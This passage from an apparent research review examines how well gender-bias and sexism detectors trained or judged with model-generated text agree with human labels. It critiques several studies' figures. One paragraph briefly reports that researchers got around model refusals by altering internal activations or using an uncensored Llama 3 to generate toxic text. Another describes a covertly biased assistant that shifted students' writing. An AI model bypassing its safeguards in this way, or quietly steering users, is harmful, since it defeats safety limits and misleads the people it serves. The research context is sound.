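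| | GPT-3.5 | 57.9 | 53.3 | 4.7 |
| | Mistral | 53.1 | 47.7 | 5.4 |
| | Llama 3 | 60.2 | 55.5 | 4.7 |

Men were described as more agentic than women in every row. When Wan and Chang split the models' text by race, this held in all 36 combinations of model, type of text and racial group. In the professor reviews by GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, Black women had the lowest agentic share of any group, at about 30%.

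Wan and Chang also conclude that models are more biased than people, but only the professor reviews in the table could support this. For biographies, the difference is larger in human text than in GPT-3.5's or Llama 3's. For letters, they found no public collection written by people, so they used the model-written ones from 2023 as a substitute.

The reviews also suggest that the classifier works poorly on informal human writing. It labelled about 78% of the sentences in students' reviews as agentic, but only 33% to 44% of those in the models' reviews. This gap is many times larger than any gender difference in the table. Students may really write less about warmth than models do. But they also write things like "tests are hard, show up to class", which is neither agentic nor communal, and the classifier may put such sentences in the agentic class. If it does so for both genders, it will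 hide differences between them.

Wan and Chang also support their classifier by arguing that its results match known inequalities. In the human biographies, men had the higher agentic share in 25 of 28 professions, with large differences for pastors, architects and software engineers. In the students' reviews, they point to accounting, sociology and chemistry, which they describe as dominated by men. The biographies are reasonable evidence, with 120 people of each gender per profession, but the review samples are so small that some departments would fit the pattern by chance. In accounting, the agentic share was 22 points higher for men, based on 20 reviews of women. In economics, it was more than 9 points higher for women, based on 10.

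In a final experiment, they added a sentence to each prompt telling the model to show no bias in language agency across gender or race. They conclude that this often makes bias worse. It sometimes did for race, but the gender difference shrank in seven of the nine combinations of model and text. In GPT-3.5's letters it fell from 4.7 points to 1.2. It grew in Mistral's letters, and in Mistral's reviews it rose from 4.1 points to 7.6. It reversed in GPT-3.5's reviews, where women had the higher agentic share by 2.6 points.

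### The agency classifier in other hands

Other researchers now use the classifier on text quite unlike its training data. In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B write career plans for fictional students. Each student had a male and a female version with the same biography. A neutral prompt told the model to rely only on the student's experience and skills, and a biased prompt steered it towards careers stereotypical of the student's gender. Llama wrote 400 plans per gender with each prompt.

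With the neutral prompt, the agentic share was 61.0% in plans for men and 59.1% in plans for women, which isn't a significant difference. The biased prompt hardly changed the share for men (63.1%) but roughly halved it for women (28.8%).

This result is encouraging because the classifier had learned from GPT-3.5's sentences and still picked up a contrast in another model's essays, so it can't have learned only GPT-3.5's stock phrases. But the contrast was extreme because the prompt asked for biased text. The biased prompt also changed the recommended jobs. With it, 93.5% of the women received a recommendation for an occupation dominated by women, and a plan to become a nurse will naturally include more sentences about caring for people. Detecting this contrast doesn't mean that the classifier can reliably measure a difference of two or three points.

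Hossain and colleagues then asked 123 university students to write one career plan each. The 40 who worked without AI described men as more agentic than women by 11.7 points. The difference was 3.2 points among students who used the neutral Llama as an assistant and 24.2 among those who used the biased one. None of the students with the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual. The study cites the 91.69% figure as evidence of the classifier's accuracy, but that figure was measured on single sentences written by GPT-3.5. Nobody has labelled a sample of the students' sentences to check whether the classifier is as accurate on them.

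Two other studies suggest that the agentic and communal pattern depends on the type of text. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that models wrote more communal and polite messages when the reader was a woman, and more agentic and direct ones when the reader was a man. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) found no broad gender difference in the number of agentic or communal words in German résumés written by several models. Résumés may offer few chances to use either style, since they consist mostly of dates, employers and qualifications. However, the study used word lists, so it could have missed differences that a sentence classifier would find.

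### Detectors that mark biased words

Some later detectors combine text written to order with closer human checking. Powers, Raza and colleagues built one, GUS-Net, which marks the individual words that carry bias rather than labelling whole sentences. For *Responsible AI in NLP* (2024), they had Mistral 7B write positive and negative statements and questions about social groups. They chose this model partly because it had no built-in restrictions that would distort such text. A request for a negative stereotype about women produced "Women are gossips."

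The labels in this dataset come from annotation, not from the requests used to generate the sentences. GPT-4o proposed which words expressed a generalisation, an unfair description or a stereotype, and five trained annotators corrected its proposals. In the example, "Women" counts as a generalisation and "gossips" as unfair. The annotators looked at every sentence, but they may have accepted some doubtful proposals because these were already on the screen. The dataset has 3,739 sentences and covers eleven kinds of bias, including gender.

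GUS-Net, which is based on BERT, reached a macro-F1 of 0.80 on held-out sentences from the same dataset. That average includes the easy "neutral" label for ordinary words (0.95). The scores for the three kinds of bias average 0.75, with 0.90 for stereotypes, 0.74 for generalisations and 0.61 for unfair descriptions.

Powers and colleagues also ran an out-of-domain test, which neither Alsharabi nor Wan and colleagues did for their classifiers. They used BABE, a collection of news sentences in which experts had marked the biased words. For each sentence, they compared the share of words that GUS-Net marked as biased with the share that the experts marked. The correlation was 0.42, so the experts' shares account for only about 18% of the variation in GUS-Net's.

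Part of the shortfall may come from the two datasets' different definitions of bias. BABE is about slanted reporting, and a news sentence can be very slanted without mentioning women, immigrants or any other group. So 0.42 probably understates how well GUS-Net finds stereotypes in human writing. Even so, the score is far lower than 0.80 would suggest, and Powers and colleagues acknowledge a gap between synthetic and real text.

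The way they requested the sentences may add to this gap. They asked only for biased statements and questions, and discarded any that didn't mention a group. A detector trained on such data may treat the word "women" itself as a sign of bias, which Sheng and colleagues prevented by masking the group. *Detecting Stereotypes and Anti-stereotypes the Correct Way Using Social Psychological Underpinnings* (Shejole and Bhattacharyya, 2025) presents a dataset, drawn mostly from human sources, that guards against this problem. It includes more than 1,800 neutral sentences that name a group, such as facts from Wikipedia, so a detector can't succeed just by looking for group names.

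Practical tools that use a detector tend to repeat its score on text from the same source as its training data. *LLM BiasScope* (2026) presents a tool that shows users what kinds of bias a chatbot's answers contain. The tool uses GUS-Net to detect bias, and the paper reports the macro-F1 of 0.80 as its accuracy. *Understanding Down Syndrome Stereotypes in LLM-Based Personas* (2025) describes a detector that checks fictional user profiles for gender and professional stereotypes. The detector was trained on an existing dataset and 500 added examples written by GPT-4, which also writes the explanation that users see next to each result.

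## Generated and human-written training data compared

To find out whether training on generated text makes a classifier worse, researchers have to train the same classifier on human-written text and test both versions on the same examples. In these comparisons, generated text has helped mainly when there were few human labels, when some classes were rare, or when a language model rewrote real text. It has usually been a poor replacement for human-written examples of sexism.

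### Replacing human tweets step by step

Birkenmaier and colleagues ran the most direct test. They kept their training set at 1,938 examples and replaced a growing share of the human-written text with text from GPT-3.5.

The researchers tried four kinds of prompt. Two asked for sexist tweets. The other two included an item from a survey scale that measures sexism, such as "Men make better engineers than women", and asked for tweets by someone who would agree with it. Within each pair, one prompt asked for new tweets and the other for rewrites of real tweets in the same style and slang.

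In a parallel experiment, the classifier sorted sentences from British party manifestos into seven political topics, with a training set of 3,500 examples. The out-of-domain tests for sexism used four other collections, and those for political topics used speeches from New Zealand's parliament. The table gives the macro-F1 scores.

| Generated share | Sexism, original source | Sexism, other sources | Topics, original source | Topics, other source |
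|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.89 | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.56 |
| 30% | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| 50% | 0.90 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.57 |
| 70% | 0.89 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 90% | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| 100% | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.48 |

The small rise at 30% and 50% for sexism isn't evidence of a benefit. The final test set from the original source had about 420 tweets, so a difference of 0.01 is roughly four tweets. Each score for generated text is also the best result from four prompts, while the all-human detector had only one result.

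Even the detector trained only on human-written data fell from 0.89 to 0.58 on other sources. Part of the drop comes from a different mix of classes. Half of the tweets in the original test were sexist, but only 11% of the posts in one of the other collections, from Reddit, were. A detector that correctly labelled 89% of each class in both collections would score 0.89 on the tweets and about 0.78 on the Reddit posts. The rest of the drop reflects worse detection, so training on human-written data doesn't guarantee that a detector will work on other sources.

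As a control, Birkenmaier and colleagues removed the generated text from each mixture and trained another detector on the human-labelled examples that remained. For sexism, these detectors did at least as well as those trained on the mixtures, at every share of generated text. The remaining human tweets were enough by themselves and the generated ones added nothing, so the flat scores up to a 70% share don't show that GPT-3.5's tweets were good substitutes.

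For political topics, most mixtures produced a better classifier than the human-labelled part of the mixture did alone, so the generated sentences helped. With 30% human text and 70% generated text, the classifier scored only 0.04 lower than when all the text was human-written. A researcher with little money for annotation might well accept that loss.

### Why the sexist tweets failed

One possible reason is that the detector learned to tell machine writing from human writing. Birkenmaier and colleagues generated only sexist tweets, because a non-sexist tweet can be about anything. If all the non-sexist examples were real tweets, then any sign of GPT-3.5's style was enough to identify a tweet in the training data as sexist.

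It is unclear whether they were. The paper describes the 100% training set as purely synthetic, which is impossible if half of it had to be non-sexist and GPT-3.5 wrote only sexist tweets. Neither the main text nor the appendix explains how the researchers filled the other half. The simplest reading is that they used real tweets and that the percentages refer to the sexist class alone. In that case, if $s$ is the generated share of the sexist class, the chance that a human-written training example is sexist is

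$$P(\text{sexist}\mid\text{human-written}) = \frac{1-s}{2-s}$$

The share of human-written training tweets that are sexist is one half with no generated text, one third when 50% of the sexist tweets are generated, one in eleven at 90%, and zero at 100%. People wrote all the test tweets, and half of those from the original source were sexist. A detector trained at the 90% level would have learned that human-written tweets are hardly ever sexist, and the scores start to fall steeply at that level.

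Several other results fit this explanation. At shares of 50% and above, the best prompt was one that rewrote real tweets, and rewrites keep more of the human style. In the political experiment, the researchers generated sentences for all seven topics, so a classifier couldn't use machine style to find the answer. A support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier, did worse than RoBERTa on the original source at every share except 100%, where it scored 0.72 and RoBERTa scored 0.64. Perhaps RoBERTa, the more powerful model, was better at finding the shortcut. On other sources, though, RoBERTa stayed slightly ahead even at 100%.

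The detector must have learned something besides the shortcut, because the shortcut alone would make it call every human tweet harmless and give it a macro-F1 of 0.33 on the balanced test, well below 0.64. But the shortcut could still have a large effect. It predicts a detector that recognises most harmless tweets and misses many sexist ones, and one that recognised 95% of the harmless tweets and only 39% of the sexist ones would score 0.64. A detector with the opposite problem, which caught 95% of the sexist tweets and wrongly flagged 61% of the harmless ones, would get the same score. Recall for each class would show which pattern occurred, but the paper reports only macro-F1.

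Birkenmaier and colleagues also wonder whether the survey scales describe the sexism in the tweets they studied. An item such as "Discrimination against women is no longer a problem in the United States" states an opinion in full, and a sexist joke or insult may look nothing like it. This is plausible, but it can't be the main cause, because then the prompts that just asked for sexist tweets should have produced much better training data. Data from those prompts did slightly worse on the original source and slightly better elsewhere.

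Guidance from social science did help with political topics, where the prompts could include definitions from the codebook that human annotators use to sort manifesto sentences. With fully generated training data, classifiers scored 0.12 higher on the original source and 0.14 higher on the New Zealand speeches when the data came from these prompts rather than plain ones.

Generating both the inclusive and the non-inclusive examples doesn't guarantee success either. In *Artificial Conversations, Real Results*, Mohammadi, Romano and colleagues (2025) built a detector for gendered wording in Italian job advertisements. They took sentences from real advertisements, replaced the job titles, adjectives and verbs with slots, and filled the slots with masculine, feminine or neutral words. *Infermiere* (a male nurse) made a sentence non-inclusive, while *insegnante* (a teacher of either gender) left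 it inclusive. The inserted words determined the labels, which left little room for the labelling errors that can occur when a model writes freely.

The researchers fine-tuned Phi-3-mini, a small language model from Microsoft, on this data. Its balanced accuracy, the average of the percentages of each class it labelled correctly, was 0.99 on synthetic test sentences and 0.70 on real text. The researchers had tried to avoid an easy synthetic test by using different templates from those in the training data. The fine-tuned model still did better on real text than GPT-4o mini (0.65), but this is weak evidence that it is the better classifier. The reported rates are consistent with a test set of 94 texts, of which Phi-3-mini labelled 67 correctly and GPT-4o mini 60.

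### Tasks on which people disagree

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Synthetic Data Generation with Large Language Models for Text Classification*, tested ten tasks and found that generated text worked worst as training data when the labels depended on personal judgment.

To rank the tasks, they showed 54 crowd workers pairs of them and asked which of the two was more objective. GPT-3.5 then wrote 3,000 examples for each label. In one version, the model received only instructions, for example to imagine being a film reviewer and write a positive review. In the other, it also saw a few real examples before it wrote each text. The researchers trained classifiers on equal amounts of human and generated text and tested them on human text. These are BERT's macro-F1 scores on six of the tasks, from more objective to more subjective:

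| Task | Human text | Generated from instructions | Generated with real examples in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Film reviews | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Spam messages | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Irony in tweets | 0.72 | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Sarcasm in headlines | 0.90 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Humour | 0.97 | 0.56 | 0.87 |

On the four most objective tasks, BERT scored an average of 0.055 lower when trained on text generated from instructions alone than when trained on human-written text. On the other six, the average gap was 0.27, and adding real examples to the prompt reduced it to about 0.11. Irony detection was the only task on which generated text gave better results. Li and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 may write ironic tweets as well as people do because they are short and creative and have few formal rules.

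Human text was generally the most varied and text generated from instructions the least, with a larger gap for the subjective tasks. If a model generates 3,000 jokes of only a few kinds, a classifier trained on them learns from a narrow range of humour.

Subjectivity probably isn't the only cause. Financial news was among the tasks that suffered most (0.83 with human text and 0.48 with text generated from instructions), perhaps because of its specialist vocabulary. The scores with human text also look suspiciously high. When crowd workers labelled samples of the humour and sarcasm data, their agreement was hardly better than chance (0.06 and 0.01, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), yet BERT scored 0.97 and 0.90 after training on the human-written sets. Some workers may have been careless, but more likely BERT had found something other than humour that separated the two classes,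 such as the kind of source each text came from.

A classifier trained on generated text can't learn such quirks, so it looks worse on a test set that contains them. The same effect may have inflated the losses in the sexism experiment. Replacing all the human training data with generated text lowered the score by 0.25 on the original source but by only 0.14 on the other collections. Human text was still clearly better on those collections, and the 0.14 difference is easier to trust.

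Sexism wasn't among the ten tasks, but people often disagree about it, so it probably belongs with the subjective ones. Within most of the ten tasks, classifiers trained on generated text were more accurate on texts whose labels people agreed on, and this pattern was usually weaker in classifiers trained on human-written text. A sexism detector trained on generated text is therefore likely to be least reliable on borderline sentences, where a moderator would most want help.

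### Rare classes and small datasets

In *The Parrot Dilemma*, Møller, Dalsgaard and colleagues (2023) examined whether a researcher with a small labelled dataset should pay people to label more text or have a model write more. For each of ten tasks, they started with 10% of a human-labelled training set, then added either the remaining human examples or imitations by GPT-4 or Llama 2, which wrote nine new texts for every original. The full training sets had up to 5,000 examples.

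The classifier scored lower when trained on GPT-4's text than when trained on human text on six tasks, and higher on four. The table gives the macro-F1 scores for the four tasks where it scored higher and for the two tasks closest to sexism.

| Task | Classes | Human text | GPT-4 | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive language (Danish) | 2 | 0.78 | 0.57 | none produced |
| Condescension | 2 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.71 |
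| Politeness | 2 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Same side of an argument | 2 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Emotions | 13 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
| Social dimensions | 9 | 0.26 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Emotions and social dimensions (whether a text conveys trust, power, support and so on) have many classes, some of them very rare. Møller and colleagues conclude that generated text is valuable for rare classes. But before generating any text, they repeated the examples of rare classes until every class was equally common. They then had the models imitate these balanced examples, while the human-labelled training sets kept their natural imbalance. The gain may therefore come partly from the balancing, which is easy to do without generated text. Training on the human-labelled data with the rare examples repeated would have been a good control.

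The other two gains came from small datasets, and one of them is hard to interpret. On the task of deciding whether two texts take the same side, the classifier trained on human text scored 0.346. A classifier that gives every text the same label would get the same score if nine out of every 17 texts had that label. The classifier trained on human text therefore seems to have learned nothing, so almost any additional text could have helped. The paper's appendix also pairs this task with a prompt for rating how intimate a question is, though that may be only a copying error.

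The offensive-language result, the most relevant to gender bias, was the largest loss of the ten (0.21). The prompt may have contributed. GPT-4's instructions were to write comments with "the same sentiment" as the original, and a new comment can keep the original's angry tone without being offensive.

Some classes in sexism datasets have so few examples that a classifier can hardly learn them, and these might benefit from generated examples. In EDOS, the large sexism dataset that *Explaining Matters* extends with generated examples, threats of harm make up 1.1% of the data (56 examples), and support for the mistreatment of individual women makes up 1.3% (75 examples).

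Training data is scarcer in languages other than English. In *Investigating Large Language Models' (LLMs) Capabilities for Sexism Detection*, Mut Altin and Saggion (2025) extended BERT's Turkish training data with text generated by GPT and DeepSeek, and with posts translated from English and Spanish. None of these additions made BERT perform as well as GPT-4o mini fine-tuned for the task. BERT and GPT-4o mini are very different models, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of the generated text. For sorting sexism into specific types, trained networks generally did better than a language model given only a prompt.

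### Editing real text

A model can also make a counterfactual edit, which changes an existing text just enough to reverse its label. If a sexist tweet about female teachers and a harmless one differ in only a few words, a classifier trained on both has to use those words rather than the topic to tell them apart.

Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues (2023), in *People Make Better Edits*, compared edits by people with edits by three models: ChatGPT, Google's Flan-T5, and Polyjuice, a version of GPT-2 made for such edits. They trained detectors for sexism and hate speech on mixtures of original texts and edits. The training sets were all the same size, so any benefit had to come from the kind of text, not the amount.

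On out-of-domain tests, human edits gave the best results for hate speech, and a random mixture of human and model edits gave the best results for sexism. ChatGPT's edits also improved on training with the original texts alone, but edits by Flan-T5 and Polyjuice gave poor results. Human edits lowered scores on data from the original source while raising them on other data, so testing only on the original source would have hidden the improvement.

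The models often failed to reverse the label. Given "I do not like female engineering teachers", ChatGPT successfully reversed it by writing that it had no preference for female or male ones. Polyjuice only replaced "engineering" with "managers". Flan-T5 changed a claim that men are more willing to take risks than women into one that they are less willing, which is still a stereotype. Two of the researchers labelled 100 edits per model for each task without seeing the originals. They found that ChatGPT had failed in 14% of its sexism edits and 42% of its hate speech edits. The combined failure rates for Polyjuice and Flan-T5 work out to about 79% for sexism and 84% for hate speech.

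These failures become wrong labels because the researchers deliberately took every label from the instruction and corrected none before training. The difference between 14% and 42% may help explain why model edits were useful for sexism but much less so for hate speech. The sexism edits only had to make sexist text harmless, while about half of the hate speech edits had to make harmless text hateful, which a chat model is trained to avoid.

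ChatGPT also changed much more of each text than people did. In the sexism data, its edits altered about 12 words or word pieces on average, compared with two or three for people. Large edits weaken the method because they give the classifier many differences to learn from besides the sexism. Both ChatGPT and people often made a sexist sentence harmless by deleting its gender words. Such pairs can teach a classifier to treat "women" as a sign of sexism, which is also a risk with GUS-Net's training data.

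In this experiment, the researchers labelled all the generated text in the sexism training sets as harmless, the reverse of what Birkenmaier and colleagues did. The generated texts were edits of human-written ones and made up only a quarter of each set. Giving all the generated text the same label evidently does little harm when it makes up such a small share of the training data.

Results on other tasks also favour starting from real text. Casula and others, cited by Mohammadi and colleagues, had a model rewrite an English dataset of abusive language. A classifier trained on the rewrites performed as well as one trained on the originals, and sometimes better. *A Rigorous Evaluation of LLM Data Generation Strategies for Low-Resource Languages* (Anikina, Cegin and colleagues, 2025) compared prompting methods in 11 languages. The most effective method was to show the model examples in the target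 language and then have a model revise the output. In some settings, this narrowed the gap between generated and real data to 5%. Both methods need some human text, so they reduce labelling but don't eliminate it.

### Sexist text that models refuse to write

A generated dataset leaves out any text that the generator refuses to write. Llama 2, for example, produced no offensive comments in Danish. With the same prompt, ChatGPT turned some of Sen and colleagues' harmless texts into hateful ones and refused to do so for others. *Large Language Models in the Abuse Detection Pipeline* (2026), a review, reports that generated abuse data often reflects each model's safety limits, including a tendency to avoid certain kinds of harmful content.

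Partial refusals are harder to notice than complete ones and can distort a dataset. Suppose a researcher requests 500 condescending tweets and 500 threats, and the model writes all the condescending tweets but refuses 90% of the threats. Threats then make up 50 of the 550 tweets, or 9%, instead of half. Threats are already one of the rarest categories in EDOS, so chat models may be most likely to refuse to write the examples that are needed most.

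Developers can get around refusals with a modified model, but this doesn't necessarily produce good training data. For *&lt;think&gt; So let's replace this phrase with insult… &lt;/think&gt;* (2025), researchers altered the internal activations of Llama 3 and Qwen models and had them write toxic versions of neutral sentences. They then used the pairs to train other models to turn toxic text into neutral text. The resulting models did up to 30% worse than models trained on human data, which the researchers attribute to the generators' small and repetitive stock of insults. Birkenmaier and colleagues used an uncensored Llama 3 that wrote sexist tweets without refusing, but replacing human tweets with its tweets led to much the same decline as replacing them with GPT-3.5's.

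## How well detectors agree with human ratings of model text

Most of the detectors described so far sort texts into classes, but readers find some sentences much more biased than others. For *Fifty Shades of Bias*, Hada and colleagues had people rate 1,000 sentences written by GPT-3.5 on a continuous scale and checked how closely several detectors matched the ratings. GPT-4 came closest, although it had no special training for the task, so it is unclear when a purpose-built detector is still worth training.

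### 1,000 statements from 500 seeds

Of the 500 seed sentences, 150 contained a gender stereotype, 150 mentioned gender without a stereotype, and 150 didn't mention gender. The other 50 were a random sample from a collection of everyday sentences.

GPT-3.5 received the seeds with some examples and an instruction either to complete the seed as a gender-biased sentence or to convert it into a statement biased against a gender. For example, to "The country discovered new land", it added that brave men had explored the land and claimed it for their king. The researchers also asked for biased conversations, but most were neutral.

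In early rounds, about 40% of the samples had forced logic. GPT-3.5 also repeated the same themes (physical attributes and jobs, usually in the form "women can't do this") and copied the sentence structure of its examples. Seeds that mentioned gender tended to produce blunt bias, which is less common in real text than subtle bias. The researchers acknowledge that some of these problems remained in the final dataset.

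Hada and colleagues also point out that GPT-3.5 could add bias to innocuous seeds. Every prompt asked for bias, so this isn't evidence that the model produces it spontaneously. Sometimes the model failed to add bias even when asked. When they read the rated statements and divided them into three groups by score, the lowest group, with 364 statements, was largely neutral. Had they used the instruction as the label, over a third of their "biased" examples would have been doubtful. The rate may be unusually high because many seeds had nothing to do with gender, but it supports the suspicion that some of Alsharabi's "biased" stories weren't biased.

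### Choosing the most and least biased of four

Comparing how biased sentences are is easier than scoring each one. It is hard to choose between 0.6 and 0.7, and one person's 0.6 may be another's 0.8. In best-worst scaling, each annotator sees four statements and picks the most and the least biased. These two choices show which statement is more biased in five of the six possible pairs, all except the pair the annotator didn't pick.

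The annotators were 20 people at Microsoft Research India, 12 men and 8 women, all with a degree and some understanding of gender bias. One of their sets contained a woman who drives carelessly and dents the car, "burly men" who clear a fallen tree, a speaker who wants to fit into her old dresses and look attractive again, and a schoolgirl with a pink backpack who chats about fashion. Suppose three annotators judge this set. If $n$ people judge a statement, $m$ of them choose it as the most biased and $l$ as the least biased, its score is

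$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{m - l}{n}\right)$$

With invented choices, the set would give these scores:

| Statement | Chosen as most biased | Chosen as least biased | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old dresses | 2 | 0 | 0.83 |
| Schoolgirl | 1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| Careless driver | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Burly men | 0 | 3 | 0.00 |

In the study, each statement appeared in eight different sets, and two or three people judged each set, so each statement's final score reflects 16 to 24 judgments.

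Every judgment adds one "most" and one "least", so the four scores in the table must average 0.5. The average of the whole dataset is about 0.5 for the same reason, and would be even if all 1,000 statements were harmless. The scores therefore rank these statements against one another, but can't show how biased GPT-3.5's text is overall.

Flattering stereotypes can also get low bias scores, because annotators were instructed to choose a favourable statement, such as "Women are great leaders", over a neutral one as the least biased. A sentence about sunlight on a woman's "delicate features", for example, scored 0.15.

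To test reliability, the researchers randomly split the judgments of each set into two halves, calculated all the scores from each half, and correlated the two results. Over 100 such splits, the average correlation was 0.86. The full scores are more reliable than those from half the data, and a standard correction estimates by how much:

$$r_{\text{full}} = \frac{2 \times 0.86}{1 + 0.86} \approx 0.92$$

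Even a perfect detector could reach a correlation of only about 0.96 with these scores, which is the square root of their reliability. But all the annotators worked for one organisation in one country, so a different group might rank the statements differently but just as consistently.

### How closely the detectors matched

The table shows each detector's correlation with the human scores and its mean squared error, the average of the squared differences from them.

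| Detector | Correlation | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.024 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.71 | 0.063 |
| Perspective, identity attack | 0.44 | 0.246 |
| BERT trained on Chinese gender-bias data | 0.41 | 0.200 |
| HateBERT trained on offensive Reddit comments | 0.38 | 0.167 |
| Perspective, toxicity | 0.32 | 0.190 |
| Perspective, insult | 0.26 | 0.237 |

Perspective is Google's tool for finding abusive comments. Its scores for profanity and threats barely correlated with gender bias (0.14 and 0.04), which makes sense because a sentence can be very sexist without containing profanity or threats.

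The comparison favours the GPT models because both received eight statements from the dataset with their human scores, which showed how the annotators used the scale. The other detectors had no such guidance, which probably explains much of their error. If the human scores were spread evenly from 0 to 1, giving every statement a score of 0.5 would produce an error of 0.083, less than half that of any detector other than the GPT models.

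Hada and colleagues trained the gender-bias classifier, a multilingual version of BERT, on labelled Chinese sentences, where it was 82% accurate, and then applied it to English. Its score of 0.41 is quite respectable under those conditions, but it isn't a fair estimate of what a small detector can do. They didn't train a small detector on any of the 1,000 rated statements, which would have been the natural comparison with GPT-4.

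GPT-3.5 scored 0.71, but it performed near chance on its own stories in Alsharabi's study. The eight examples may have helped, and the labels from human readers probably mattered too.

GPT-4's scores have a correlation of 0.81 with the human ones, below the ceiling of 0.96, and account for about 66% of the variation in them ($0.81^2$). Hada and colleagues don't report how well a single rater does, so GPT-4 may be better or worse than an average annotator. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) compares its model ratings with both an estimated ceiling and the correlation between a typical rater and the others.

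### Good scores with poor reasons

Hada and colleagues told GPT-4 the scores it had given 60 statements and asked it for a reason for each. They found that the reasons were often flawed, but they don't say how often. The examples below are shortened.

| Statement | Human score | GPT-4's score | GPT-4's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker shares secrets with a sister, who is a best friend | 0.02 | 0.10 | It assumes the sister is a best friend |
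| She delayed the trip with constant stops and took forever to get ready | 0.61 | 0.25 | It blames a woman, but not too strongly |
| His room looked boring, as if he had no interest in style | 0.10 | 0.38 | Very little bias and no stereotype about men |
| A grandfather tells his grandsons that boys don't cry | 0.65 | 0.82 | It discourages boys from showing emotion |

The first reason treats a stated fact as an assumption. The second doesn't account for the old joke about women taking too long to get ready. According to the third, there is almost no bias, yet GPT-4 scored that statement higher than the one about the trip. The reason given for the grandfather example is sound, and only that example states its stereotype explicitly.

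A model's bias scores can correlate highly with human ratings even when its reasons for them are poor. The most biased group contained many explicit comparisons of women and men, which a model can rate as highly biased without identifying what is wrong with each one. GPT-4 also wrote its reasons after scoring the statements, so those reasons may not describe how it chose the scores. Tools that show users a model's explanation of a bias score therefore need a separate check of the explanations.

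Human ratings aren't always more reliable than a detector's. GPT-4 gave the "delicate features" sentence 0.28, higher than the annotators did, because the sentence could suggest that women are fragile. That objection to a flattering stereotype is reasonable, and much of the disagreement may come from how the scale is defined.

### OpenAI's test with users' names

OpenAI uses a language model as a judge in its bias tests. Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues examined whether ChatGPT answers users differently depending on their names, which it can store and use in later chats (*First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, 2024). They used 1.1 million real prompts to generate answers for users with typically female and typically male names. GPT-4o then judged whether the difference between two answers amounted to a harmful stereotype.

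At first, the researchers told GPT-4o which answer had gone to the woman. It labelled almost any difference harmful, and often did so again when they swapped the genders. They fixed this by hiding the genders and asking GPT-4o which assignment of the two answers to a man and a woman, if either, would be a harmful stereotype. GPT-4o judged each pair twice, once in each order.

A single pair can look stereotyped by chance. "ECE" can mean early childhood education or electrical and computer engineering. Suppose a user asks for ECE project ideas and the model picks each meaning half the time, whatever the name. In 25% of pairs, the woman gets teaching projects and the man engineering ones, and in another 25% it is the other way round. The researchers therefore subtracted one rate from the other:

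$$H = P(\text{stereotype}) - P(\text{reverse stereotype})$$

Here $H$ is zero, as it should be for a model that ignores the name.

Crowd workers rated 50 pairs of answers to public prompts to validate GPT-4o as a judge. GPT-4o's ratings had a correlation of 0.86 with the average human ratings (95% confidence interval about 0.76 to 0.92) and matched their direction for 90% of the pairs. The researchers chose pairs from across the whole range of GPT-4o's ratings, which tends to raise a correlation. In ordinary chats, almost all pairs have ratings close to zero, and agreement on such small differences would probably be weaker.

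The judge agreed less with people on questions other than gender, so validating a judge on gender evidently doesn't validate it for everything else it might rate. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.67 for stereotypes about Black users, 0.34 for stereotypes about Hispanic users, and 0.48 for which answer used simpler language. In one pair of grammar corrections, GPT-4o rated one answer as simpler with complete certainty, while people slightly favored the other.

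On random chats, $H$ was below 0.1% for all six models tested. It was highest for requests to write a story, at more than 2% for GPT-3.5 and under 1% for the newer models. On 19 tasks chosen partly because they showed bias, the rates were about 3 to 12 times higher before reinforcement learning than after. This is unusually direct evidence that reinforcement learning reduces one kind of bias, although it relies on GPT-4o's ratings.

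The test only detects differences between users, so these low rates are compatible with the stereotypes that other researchers found in stories. If ChatGPT made every nurse a woman in every user's story, $H$ would be zero.

OpenAI now runs a harder version of the test for its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. This version uses more than 600 prompts that produced high rates of bias in GPT-4o mini, and the user gives a name at the start of the chat. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5 (2026) reports rates of 1.28% for GPT-5.1, 1.00% for GPT-5.2, 0.88% for GPT-5.4 and 1.12% for GPT-5.5. It describes GPT-5.5 as on par with GPT-5.1 and within the margin of error of the other two, so there is no clear trend.

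OpenAI had already divided these figures by ten to allow for the difficult prompts, so the measured rates were about 9% to 13%. The reduced figures are still far above the 0.1% in the 2024 study, but the two tests differ too much to show that the newer models are more biased.

OpenAI still uses GPT-4o as the judge, including in its later card for GPT-5.6. Keeping the same judge makes successive models easier to compare. But the cards rely on the 2024 comparison with human ratings, which used answers from much older models, and GPT-4o may not match human ratings as well on GPT-5.6's answers as it did on those.

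### When related models write and judge the text

In both studies, the model that rated the text came from the same company as the model that wrote it. The human ratings were independent of both models, so the agreement isn't circular. GPT-4 couldn't reach 0.81 agreement with the human ratings just by classifying text as biased in the same way as GPT-3.5.

The selection of sentences could still have helped GPT-4. When asked for bias, GPT-3.5 writes the kinds it has learned to associate with the word. If GPT-4 has learned the same kinds, the test will contain few sentences that it would miss. For example, if neither model has learned to associate bias with appraisals that credit men's results to talent and women's to effort, GPT-3.5 won't write such an appraisal on request, and GPT-4 won't be tested on one. Hada and colleagues acknowledge that their statements cover a limited range of themes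 and may miss sexism that people have experienced. The correlation of 0.81 is therefore good evidence that GPT-4 can judge bias that GPT-3.5 writes on request, but much weaker evidence that it can judge bias in human writing.

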